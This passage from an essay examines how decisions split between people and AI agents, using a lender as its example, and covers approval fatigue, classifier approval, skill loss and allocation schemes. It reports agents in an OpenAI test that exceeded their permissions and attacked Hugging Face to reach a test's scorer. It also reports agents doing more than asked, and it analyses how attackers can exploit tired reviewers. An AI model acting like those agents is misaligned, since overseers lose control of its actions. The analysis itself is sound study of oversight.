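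On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took around ten actions per instruction. It took about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

The lender's managers and its software divide decisions in a similar way. The managers plan when they set the limit at a 10% risk of default, and the software executes when it settles how to treat a missing payslip. But how the software treats the payslip may determine whether a particular applicant gets her loan. A count of decisions gives each one the same weight, so it doesn't show when a user makes most of the planning decisions but leaves the most important decision to the agent.

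People can give an agent more to do and still understand the work. In Anthropic's study, users whom a model rated as experts in their task set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with five for novices. Between 28% and 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in success supported by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 15% of novice sessions. However, models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and Anthropic could not check whether anyone went on to use the code. The study also left out sessions that ran without a user taking part, which make up a substantial share of use.

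### What a 97% approval rate means

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic sees these numbers as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions stop paying attention to them. But it also says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful user would approve too.

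The approval rate alone cannot settle which explanation is right. Let e be the share of requests that a careful user would refuse, c the share of those that the actual user refuses, and h the share of acceptable requests that she refuses anyway. Then

refusal rate = e × c + (1 − e) × h

Three very different users would all approve 97% of requests:

| User | Requests that deserve refusal (e) | Share of these she refuses (c) | Share of acceptable requests she refuses (h) |
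|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and makes no mistakes | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Misses most of the bad requests | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Refuses at random | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. They may well do so, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step of a 16-step plan, she would also reject about 39% of such plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶).

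Interviews and incident reports give more direct evidence. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were rushed. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or a deadline rather than growing trust.

Users may also be unable to tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, they had approved a request that displayed a command but not its effect on their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The analysis covers only reported problems, so it cannot show how often approval goes wrong, but it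 shows that closer attention to the request would not always have helped.

Anthropic also tested attention directly, hiring 1,053 testers through a research company who knew only that they were in a coding study. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

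The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only part of the result, since about 83% approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers were also working on someone else's project, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Programmers protecting their own company's data might approve such a command less often.

Users may approve most of an agent's requests partly out of habit and partly because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous request and one who catches none will differ in their approval rates by only a tenth of a percentage point. We should therefore expect a high approval rate for a reliable agent, and we can learn almost nothing from it about whether users would refuse the rare dangerous request.

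### Letting a second model approve

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. A second model, a classifier, now checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Claude then looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

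The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had let through. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

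Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. In the announcement, it reports that business customers who use automatic approval submit about 25% more code changes, describes four satisfied customers, and includes a security test in which a rival product from OpenAI did worse. That interest doesn't justify dismissing a gap as large as that between 89% and 13.6%, but it is a reason to ask whether inattentive testers are the right comparison. Anthropic reported in the earlier post that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. It also wrote that the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

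The missed actions also show that the classifier assesses consent as well as danger. In most of those that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for instance because she had approved something similar before. Suppose a loan officer approves one refusal over a missing payslip, and the classifier then lets through every refusal of that kind. The classifier has determined how far her approval extends, and she may not know there was anything to decide.

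An agent's permissions also cover more than what a user asked for. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than requested while staying in the workspace they were allowed to use. A record would show those actions as permitted, although nobody had asked for them.

### Messages that people send as their own

People can also hand over decisions to a chatbot that has no tools. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland,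 pressure her into putting economic needs first, or write a public comment for her that does not express what she thinks.

It is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured each conversation's potential to lead to disempowerment, as rated by a model. The most common severe kind was potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Programming records may therefore be a poor guide to areas where more depends on a person's values.

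In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner or someone they were interested in. Claude wrote complete messages and told them when to send them, and the users appeared to send them with few or no changes. Because the users sent the messages themselves, someone reading a record of their actions would attribute every decision to them. Some users later regretted messages Claude had drafted and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

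Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the chatbot to mention it. User ratings would not reveal the problem either. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. That could be because people like being flattered, or because some of them really want to defer. Deferring to advice is not disempowering if the resulting action fits the person's own values.

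### Skills that people stop using

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed cancer specialists through their first year with an AI system that drafts plans for radiation treatment. A good plan delivers enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the healthy organs around it. The 42 participants worked for a hospital group with five sites and included 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which they asked people to think aloud as they worked.

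Planning became 15% faster, and the plans were slightly better. But one dosimetrist, who used to produce three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to plan without the AI, it took them longer than it used to.

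This evidence is mostly what people noticed about themselves. There was no comparison group, and the exercise without AI was small and informal. During the year, the researchers also added a software feature that showed who had made earlier decisions and why. People also reacted differently. One participant made at least one plan a week without the AI to stay in practice, and a senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy.

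Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a similar result from Poland, in a study of doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They received an AI system that points out adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, but it was available only on some days. In the three months before it arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, a fall of about a fifth. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed.

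King's College London's *Healthcare professionals welcome AI in cancer treatment* reports a more positive reaction. Radiotherapy staff liked software that outlined healthy organs because it produced the routine first drafts and left them to judge and correct the results. Both findings can be true, since people can welcome a tool and still lose skill by using it.

Lost skill affects who decides even if the approval procedure stays the same. A dosimetrist who can quickly make her own plan can compare the AI's plan with it. If she loses that ability, she can still reject the AI's plan, but with less basis. One physicist in the study by Ehsan and colleagues said he always checked the AI and sometimes doubted himself even when he disagreed with it.

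### Goals that came from other agents

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account by three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board the agents used to communicate. People had given the agents their original tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. On the board, the agents also received requests and assignments from one another, which they may have treated as instructions.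 One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with that one agent.

No person asked for the attack, but the agents' reasons for joining were more mixed than Levine's remark about a goal from another AI agent suggests. METR examined 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, and many had several reasons:

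| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the program that scored the test | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or the agents had divided it up | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

For most of the agents, then, the attack was an instrumental goal, meant to help them pass a test. The people who set the test had not wanted them to pass it this way. Only a quarter appeared to join because of an assignment or a division of labour.

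However, the assigned task does not explain why some agents took risks to get information for the others, when those risks would probably make them fail their own task. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this tendency. If so, training had given them an aim that sometimes competed with their assigned task.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it might be unethical. One declined to take part for that reason. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. The agents appear to have weighed reasons and then chosen, although the reasons a model writes down are not always the ones that produced its behaviour.

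The numbers make these findings look more certain than they are. AI models did much of the analysis and made mistakes, some of which the researchers noticed only later. The researchers did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. About 7% of the records contained small passages that the agents had falsified. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published account.

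A lender could face a much milder version of the same problem. Suppose one agent looks for fraud and another handles loan applications. The fraud agent sends the other a message advising caution with employees of a certain firm, and the other agent starts refusing them. The managers asked both agents to prevent losses, but no one at the lender decided to refuse all of that firm's employees. If the lender records only what people type and approve, it will find no instruction that explains the refusals.

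### What clicks cannot reveal

A click on "approve" shows that a person allowed an action, but not whether she would have refused a different one. Under List's condition of causal control, her judgement controls the outcome only if a different judgement would have led to a different result. An officer who reads every file and agrees with the software meets this condition, while one who would have clicked "approve" whatever the screen displayed does not, though the two may leave identical records. To tell them apart, the lender would have to give them some files where the software's recommendation is clearly wrong, much as Anthropic planted commands among its testers' requests.

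The absence of a click is even harder to interpret. When an agent runs with automatic approval and nobody interrupts it, the user may be following every step or may be away. She may also have turned on automatic approval months ago for a less important task. Someone may check the result later, outside the system that keeps the record. Anthropic acknowledges that its data on other companies' agents would miss such a review.

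Planted errors can reveal whether someone is paying attention only where people agree on what counts as an error. Whether an applicant with a 7% risk of default should get a loan depends on how bad a default would be. Suppose the software recommends refusing the loan and the officer approves the refusal. The officer may have weighed the cost of a default herself, or she may have accepted a manager's estimate of it without knowing that the software used one.

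## How to divide decisions between people and AI agents

A lender that cannot tell from its records who decided past applications can still plan who should decide future ones. Engineers call this function allocation. They list the tasks in a system of people and machines and decide who or what should do each one. Most of their ideas come from aircraft, factories and power stations, and are decades older than AI agents.

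### Giving each task to whoever does it better

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared people with machines in 11 statements, now known as the Fitts list. People were judged better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from examples and exercising judgement. Machines were judged better at reacting fast, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then clearing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list means designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

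Critics have called the list crude and static. De Winter and Dodou defend it in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011), arguing that it captures the main regularity of automation, that automating a task makes sense if and only if a machine does it better. They add that Fitts and his co-authors never meant the list to be final, since they could not foresee what engineers would build. Several entries are now out of date, because language models reason from examples, and an AI agent that notices a missing payslip and writes to the applicant is improvising in a small way.

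The comparison works well for predicting defaults, because the lender can check old predictions against what borrowers did. If the software's estimates are more accurate than the officers', the software should make them. Valuing outcomes has no correct answer to check against, so the comparison fails there. Fitts's "judgement" covers both skills, so a lender that relied on the list might let its software value outcomes too once it predicted well.

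Other critics found a paradox in the list. If someone can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, so people are left with whatever nobody can describe. Fitts had noticed this himself by 1962. But an exact description of a task doesn't settle who should do every part of it. If managers put the cost of a default at 9,000, a machine can apply that figure perfectly, but choosing it is still the managers' job.

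### Automating four functions separately

Later researchers asked how far to automate a task, not only whether to. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the bottom, the person does everything. Halfway up, the computer suggests one option and carries it out if she approves. At the next level it acts unless she objects within a set time, and at the top it acts without regard to her.

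Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions, and a designer can automate each one to a different degree. For the lender, the choices might look like this:

| Function | Little automation | Some automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Officer requests every document | Software fetches the credit report, officer requests the rest | Software fetches and requests everything |
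| Analysing it | Officer estimates the risk | Software marks unusual entries | Software calculates the probability of default |
| Selecting a decision | Officer chooses | Software proposes, officer approves | Software chooses |
| Carrying it out | Officer writes the letter | Software drafts it, officer sends it | Software sends the letter or the money |

Whether a system only predicts or also decides is therefore a design choice. The lender can fully automate the analysis and leave the selection to an officer, which makes the model a predictor, or automate the selection too, which makes the same model part of a decider. This separation works only if the model's estimates contain no hidden value judgment, unlike the score that gives errors about defaults double weight.

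Parasuraman and colleagues suggest choosing a degree of automation by first asking how it affects people's workload and understanding of the situation, and whether it makes them complacent or erodes their skills. They would then consider how reliable the automation is and what happens if it is wrong.

The scheme has no separate row for valuing outcomes. It includes this step in "selecting a decision", even when managers have already valued the outcomes by setting a cut-off. The lender should therefore treat setting the values and applying them as two functions, which it can give to different people or automate to different degrees.

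The rows also affect one another. An officer who decides freely but sees only the documents that the software selected has less control than the third row suggests. Such effects may help explain why the models predict poorly. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with their colleague Kaber that such models often fail to predict what happens in complex workplaces. The four functions are a good checklist for a designer, but the lender would have to observe its own officers to learn how a given setting affects them.

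### User roles and agent profiles

An AI agent moves back and forth between the four functions many times in one task, so newer schemes describe its relationship with the user as a whole. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the role that remains for the user:

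| User's role | What the agent does | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Officer works through the file and asks for a summary of the bank statements |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Agent checks the income while the officer phones the employer, and she can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads, but asks for knowledge and preferences | Agent asks how much weight to give seasonal earnings |
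| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches an action that needs consent | Agent prepares a refusal and asks the officer to confirm it |
| Observer | Works alone throughout | Agent sends the refusal, and the officer can only read the log or switch the agent off |

The same model could work at any of these levels, since even a very capable agent can stop and ask before each step. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as something developers choose rather than a by-product of capability.

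Moving a person from consultant to approver changes who decides what matters. A consultant contributes preferences before the agent reaches an answer, for example by saying how much weight seasonal earnings deserve, whereas an approver sees the finished answer and has to find a reason to object. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that approvers may end up rubber-stamping, and that the only difference between an approver and an observer may then be that the approver carelessly clicks to approve.

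They also propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue each certificate for a particular combination of model, tools and environment, so adding a tool could invalidate it. To find an agent's level, assessors would let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then add human help until it succeeded often enough. A lender would learn how much help the agent needs, but not whether the lender's officers actually give that help. An agent that waits for approval could get the same result even if the assessor approved everything without reading it.

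This scale leaves out the loan applicant, because she is not the user. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish people who delegate authority to an agent from those who, like the applicant, are affected by its actions. Affected people need their own ways to find out what happened, contest it and have it put right. Zhu and Cai also doubt that any single ladder of autonomy is useful. They separately consider what an agent has permission to change, how long its goals and permissions last, and how directly its actions reach the world. A lender's agent that drafts letters unsupervised for months might be less dangerous than one that runs for a minute with access to the payment system.

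Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, likewise replace the ladder with a profile. They rate an agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, on efficacy (how much it can change, and how much its surroundings matter to people), on the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and on generality, the range of tasks it can handle. Their examples are older systems, but they show how differently the four can combine:

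| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each rating is relevant to a different safeguard. Agents with more autonomy need closer monitoring, and those with more efficacy need stricter safety requirements. Complex goals make it harder to check whether an agent is doing what people wanted, and a general agent can cause trouble in several fields at once.

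Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions. The lender's software that recommends and its software that decides differ in the same way. But the efficacy scale doesn't quite fit them. It distinguishes simulated environments, environments that an agent can influence only through people, and physical environments. A program that emails a refusal acts without a human intermediary and moves no physical object, yet someone may lose her home as a result. The lender would do better to ask what an action does to the applicant and whether anyone can reverse it.

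Zhu and Cai suggest a rule, which they call justified delegation, for raising any of these levels. An organisation should let an agent do more only where there is evidence that its authority has limits, that someone or something will detect its failures, that recovery is possible, and that people have suitable control. They warn that a takeover button does not prove that anyone is in control, which depends on what the person at the button can still notice and do.

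### The irony of automation

In most of these designs, a person watches the machine and steps in when something goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this job is difficult. In the industrial plants it describes, designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operator. She had to judge whether the machine was doing the job properly, even though it was there because it did the job better than she did. She also had fewer chances to practise, and even a motivated person cannot keep her attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The more advanced the system is, the more may depend on an operator whom it has left unprepared.

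A loan officer who receives only the strangest 10% of files no longer sees hundreds of ordinary payslips, so she gradually loses her sense of what an ordinary one looks like. She needs that sense to recognise a forgery.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, extends the argument to AI agents with the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer". They observe that an agent's user must do her own work while supervising the agent, and that approving quickly helps her get her own work done. They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The agents would then become harder to supervise without anyone intending it.

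Their remedies are meant to make the reviewer think, save her attention for what needs it, and keep up her skills. She could record her own view before she sees the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. Developers could have the agent present related actions together instead of interrupting her for each one, and let ordinary software check whatever requires no judgement. Her employer could give her breaks, move her between tasks, and have her regularly do the work without AI. The employer could also plant known errors to see whether she catches them, and make sure she does not benefit from approving an output.

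These remedies have drawbacks, some of which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out. Recording how long a reviewer spends on each file is a form of workplace surveillance, and a reviewer who knows the lender is timing her may leave files open for longer. People may also dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. The three researchers collected the remedies from many fields, and it is not yet clear how well the remedies work together on AI agents.

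They reply to three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This is a real difference, but people do adapt when they learn about their mistakes, as the programmers who supervised a coding agent seemed to. The risk is greatest where such feedback is rare, as it is for refused loans.

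Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that these can help, but a tired reviewer may not read an explanation carefully, and no screen design will make the three-hundredth file of the day as interesting as the first.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can reliably give AI systems the right aims. The reply is that nobody has shown this to be possible, and that training on the approvals of inattentive people would make it less likely. This is convincing for systems trained on approvals, but weaker as an argument against using a second model as the supervisor. Anthropic's classifier caught far more planted dangerous commands than human testers did. People might therefore do better to check the supervising model, at least for dangers that everyone recognises.

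### When more review catches fewer errors

If attention is limited, the number of cases that a lender refers to its officers affects how well they judge each one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for people who approve the actions of AI agents. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action, after a load of ℓ reviews, is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of cases she can review before she tires, s is how much her reliability falls with each further case, and r_min is the lowest it can go. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous case among the first 25, has a 60% chance at the 45th, and from the 65th onwards catches only one in five.

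Suppose one officer could review any of 200 applications in a day, and the software has made a serious error in 20 of them. It can pick out the 50 files it is least sure about, and these contain 16 of the errors. If the errors are spread evenly within each group of files, the model gives these results:

| What the officer reviews | Errors in those files | Errors she catches on average |
|---|---|---|
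| The 50 most doubtful files | 16 | 13.9 |
| All 200, in random order | 20 | 7.6 |
| All 200, the most doubtful first | 20 | 14.8 |

Reviewing everything in random order catches about half as many errors as reviewing a quarter of the files, because the officer uses up her attention on routine applications. The last row shows that the order causes this drop. An extra file at the end of the day can't make her miss an error she has already caught, so the model gives no reason to skip it. But the model leaves out the risk that a tired officer might overturn correct answers, which is a reason to stop earlier. Loan applications can wait a few hours, so the lender can sort them, but an agent's actions usually need an answer as they arise.

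Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy referred 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while referring every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Both rates are high because the program that rated the risks was weak on these cases. The reviewer was simulated and her fatigue was assumed, so the result shows what would happen if people tired in this way, not how fast they tire.

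An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In the simulation, under a policy that referred 88% of routine actions, a malicious action got through 40% of the time when it followed 50 harmless ones. Under a policy that referred 26%, malicious actions started getting through only after about 100 harmless ones. Fraudsters could similarly send the lender dozens of odd but honest applications before a forged one.

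It may also be unclear which cases are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Simulated reviewers are only a stand-in for people, but they disagreed mostly about how much risk to accept, so a rule for referring cases contains a value judgement. Where the outcome eventually becomes known, as it does for the lender's defaults, Turan recommends testing the predictions of people and software against it and using whichever predicts better.

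A program can learn when to refer a case to a person, rather than follow a fixed rule. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a program to assign each image in a series to either an AI classifier or a person, taking into account how many images the person had already judged. The person's accuracy rose at first as they warmed up, then declined. In one version it started at 80%, peaked at 95% and fell towards 50%. The program could therefore give the person a hard image early in the session and give an equally hard one to the AI later. It also had to keep the person's share of the work within set limits.

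On four sets of images, dividing the work this way was more accurate than leaving it all to either the AI or the person. Each image had a single decider, which may explain why the result differs from the experiments in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two. In those experiments, people mostly saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. The people in this study were also simulated, with errors that did not depend on how hard the image was. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical. One such case cannot establish the shape of the curve, so the lender would have to measure it for its own officers.

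### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

One response to such fragile supervision is to limit what agents can do. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow as they give up more control. Errors add up over many steps, an agent with access to a bank account can empty it, and an agent that writes its own programs can do things its developers did not know they needed to prevent. The paper found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit.

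In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that there was no attack. This example is a good argument for keeping people in charge of rare, catastrophic and irreversible actions, especially when they have a second source of information. It is less relevant to small loans, where the lender makes thousands of similar decisions and can correct many of its mistakes.

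Mitchell and colleagues define a "fully autonomous" agent as one that can write and run code beyond predefined constraints. Most coding agents would be only partly autonomous by this definition, because they usually work within limits on which files and networks they can reach. The definition concerns control over the program, not over what happens to people. A simple rule that refuses every applicant above a 10% risk writes no code, so it isn't fully autonomous in this sense, even if it refuses thousands of people without anyone looking at their files.

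Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a much more capable AI should remain under some human control, although defenders of full autonomy hope it could help correct human error or solve global problems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take a similar view, with an exception only for a system that has reliable aims, limited capabilities and no effect outside a contained setting. Feng and colleagues would also consider full autonomy in closed environments, or where someone can show that human intervention worsens results.

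That last condition is the best argument for letting the lender's software decide individual applications. People often reduce accuracy on tasks that AI does better, and a rejected applicant gains nothing when an officer overrides a correct decision. But this argument applies only to single cases and gives the lender no reason to let the software change its own limit, give itself access to more accounts, or keep running after a manager has stopped it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed what can happen when the limits on such powers fail. A lender can therefore accept the proposal against full autonomy and still let its software decide most applications, as long as people set the software's aims and permissions and can take them back.

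### An allocation for the lender

Suppose the lender receives 600 applications a day and its software predicts defaults more accurately than its officers do. The software should make the predictions, and senior managers should set values for the gain from a repaid loan, the loss from a default, the harm to a borrower who defaults, and the harm to an applicant whom the lender wrongly turns away. The managers should write down their reasons, ask people such as debt advisers about the harms, and keep the figures in code that the software cannot edit. If they settle on a gain of 1,000 and a total loss of 9,000, the limit is a 10% risk of default.

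Officers would not choose their own figures for each applicant, because then two identical applicants could get different answers depending on the officer. This makes an officer's role smaller. In return, she can report cases where the managers' values lead to a result that seems wrong, and the managers have to reply.

Her time is better spent on applications where she can learn something that would change the decision than on those closest to the limit. At a risk of 9.5%, the expected profit is only 50, so either decision costs the lender little if the estimate is right. Suppose instead that the software would refuse an applicant with an estimated risk of 12%, but a phone call to his employer will show, with equal probability, that the true risk is either 4% or 20%. The lender gains 600 by lending in the first case and refuses him in the second, so the call is worth 300 on average. For an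 applicant at 30% whose risk might turn out to be 25% or 35%, the same call is worth nothing, because the lender would refuse him either way.

The lender could therefore divide a day's applications as follows:

| Application | Number | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and consistent, risk below the limit | 400 | Software grants it |
| Complete and consistent, risk above the limit | 140 | Software refuses it, and the applicant can ask for an officer |
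| Documents that conflict, circumstances the policy does not cover, or a very large loan | 60 | Officer |

If one in ten of the refused applicants asks for an officer, that adds 14 files. The officers should also receive six files a day chosen at random from those the software settles. Otherwise the software determines everything they see, and they lose touch with ordinary applications. This brings the total to 80 files, which take 20 hours at 15 minutes each, or five hours for each of four officers. Officers would need 100 hours to decide every application. Each officer has 20 files, below the example's capacity of 25, though the lender would have to find out where its own officers begin to tire. The law may require the lender to involve officers more often.

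An officer should first see the application and its documents without the software's score or recommendation. She notes whether the documents seem genuine, whether anything is missing, and whether the applicant has circumstances the policy wasn't written for, such as being a pensioner with no payslips. Once she has written down a provisional answer, the screen shows the estimated risk and the reasons for it, and she can change her answer. The software is better at estimating risk, so her task is to find facts it lacks. If she corrects the stated income, the software recalculates the risk.

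Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. The lender can reverse a refusal, so the letter should give the main reason and offer a review by someone who had no part in the first decision. But an applicant who needs urgent repairs should reach an officer the same day. The lender can't easily recover money that a borrower has already spent, so an officer approves very large loans before any payment. The program code around the model should block payment on these loans until the officer approves them, whatever the model's output.

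Other errors are visible only in the totals. If a message from another agent makes the software turn down everyone who works for a certain firm, an officer who sees one of those files may notice nothing odd. Whenever refusals rise well above their usual level, say from 150 a day to 200, or jump for one employer or neighbourhood, the lender could hold back the letters until a manager finds out why.

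The lender also needs to know whether it refuses people who would have repaid. To find out, it could lend to a small random sample of applicants just above the limit. At a risk of 11%, each such loan loses 100 on average, so 100 loans would cost about 10,000. The lender would then learn how often these applicants default.

To check that officers really do catch problems, the lender could mix copies of closed files into their work, some with a forged payslip or a circumstance that the policy does not cover. If an officer catches 12 out of 15, her true rate could be from about 52% to 96%, so the lender should collect results over several months before it judges anyone. It should also compare catch rates at the start and end of the day to see how quickly officers tire.

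A second test uses the same closed file but randomly shows half of the officers a recommendation to grant and the other half a recommendation to refuse. If their final answers mostly follow the recommendation, the software is deciding, even if the officers are formally responsible. If the answers depend on the documents, the officers are contributing to the decision. For this to hold for real applications, officers' answers must take effect without a manager's permission, and their pay must not depend on how many files they close or how often they agree with the software.

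The managers' role needs a test too. They could raise the loss from a default to 19,000 in a copy of the system and run last month's applications again. If the software still grants loans to applicants with a risk of 7%, something other than the managers' figures is determining who gets a loan. If the officers fail their tests, the lender could give them fewer files or more time. If that doesn't help, it should stop counting their review as a safeguard and rely on checks that work.

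## Responsibility, law and collective control

Even if software decides loan applications at least as well as officers do, a lender may have reasons other than accuracy to keep an officer involved. A refused applicant can ask the officer for an explanation and blame her if she was careless, and the law may entitle the applicant to a human review. If people across a society hand enough of these decisions to software, they may also lose the ability to take them back.

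### Who answers for the result

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible for what it does because that person could control it, or at least foresee how it would behave. If a machine keeps learning while in use, perhaps nobody can do either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harms they cause.

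Suppose the lender's AI agent in the port town, which noted that ferry crews are paid irregularly, starts refusing loans to everyone who works on a ferry, including a deckhand who would have repaid. The company that trained the model has never heard of these crews, the managers' policy does not mention them, and no officer sees the files.

One reply is that responsibility does not require control over each result. The managers chose to let a learning system decide without supervision, knowing it would learn things they had not foreseen. A person who lets a strange dog loose among children is responsible if it bites, even though she could not have predicted the bite. The managers could also have noticed the jump in refusals for one employer. But this reply applies only to harms that reasonable care would have prevented.

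For the remaining harms, the law can make the lender pay without proof of fault. The deckhand would get his money even though nobody deserved blame, as is already the case with many accidents. Whether this leaves a gap in responsibility depends partly on whether the software is an agent. If it is a mechanism, the refusal resembles a brake failing despite good maintenance. If it weighed reasons and chose badly, there is no one to answer for that choice. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that even this leaves no gap, because holding someone responsible covers several practices, and some of them remain available when others fail.

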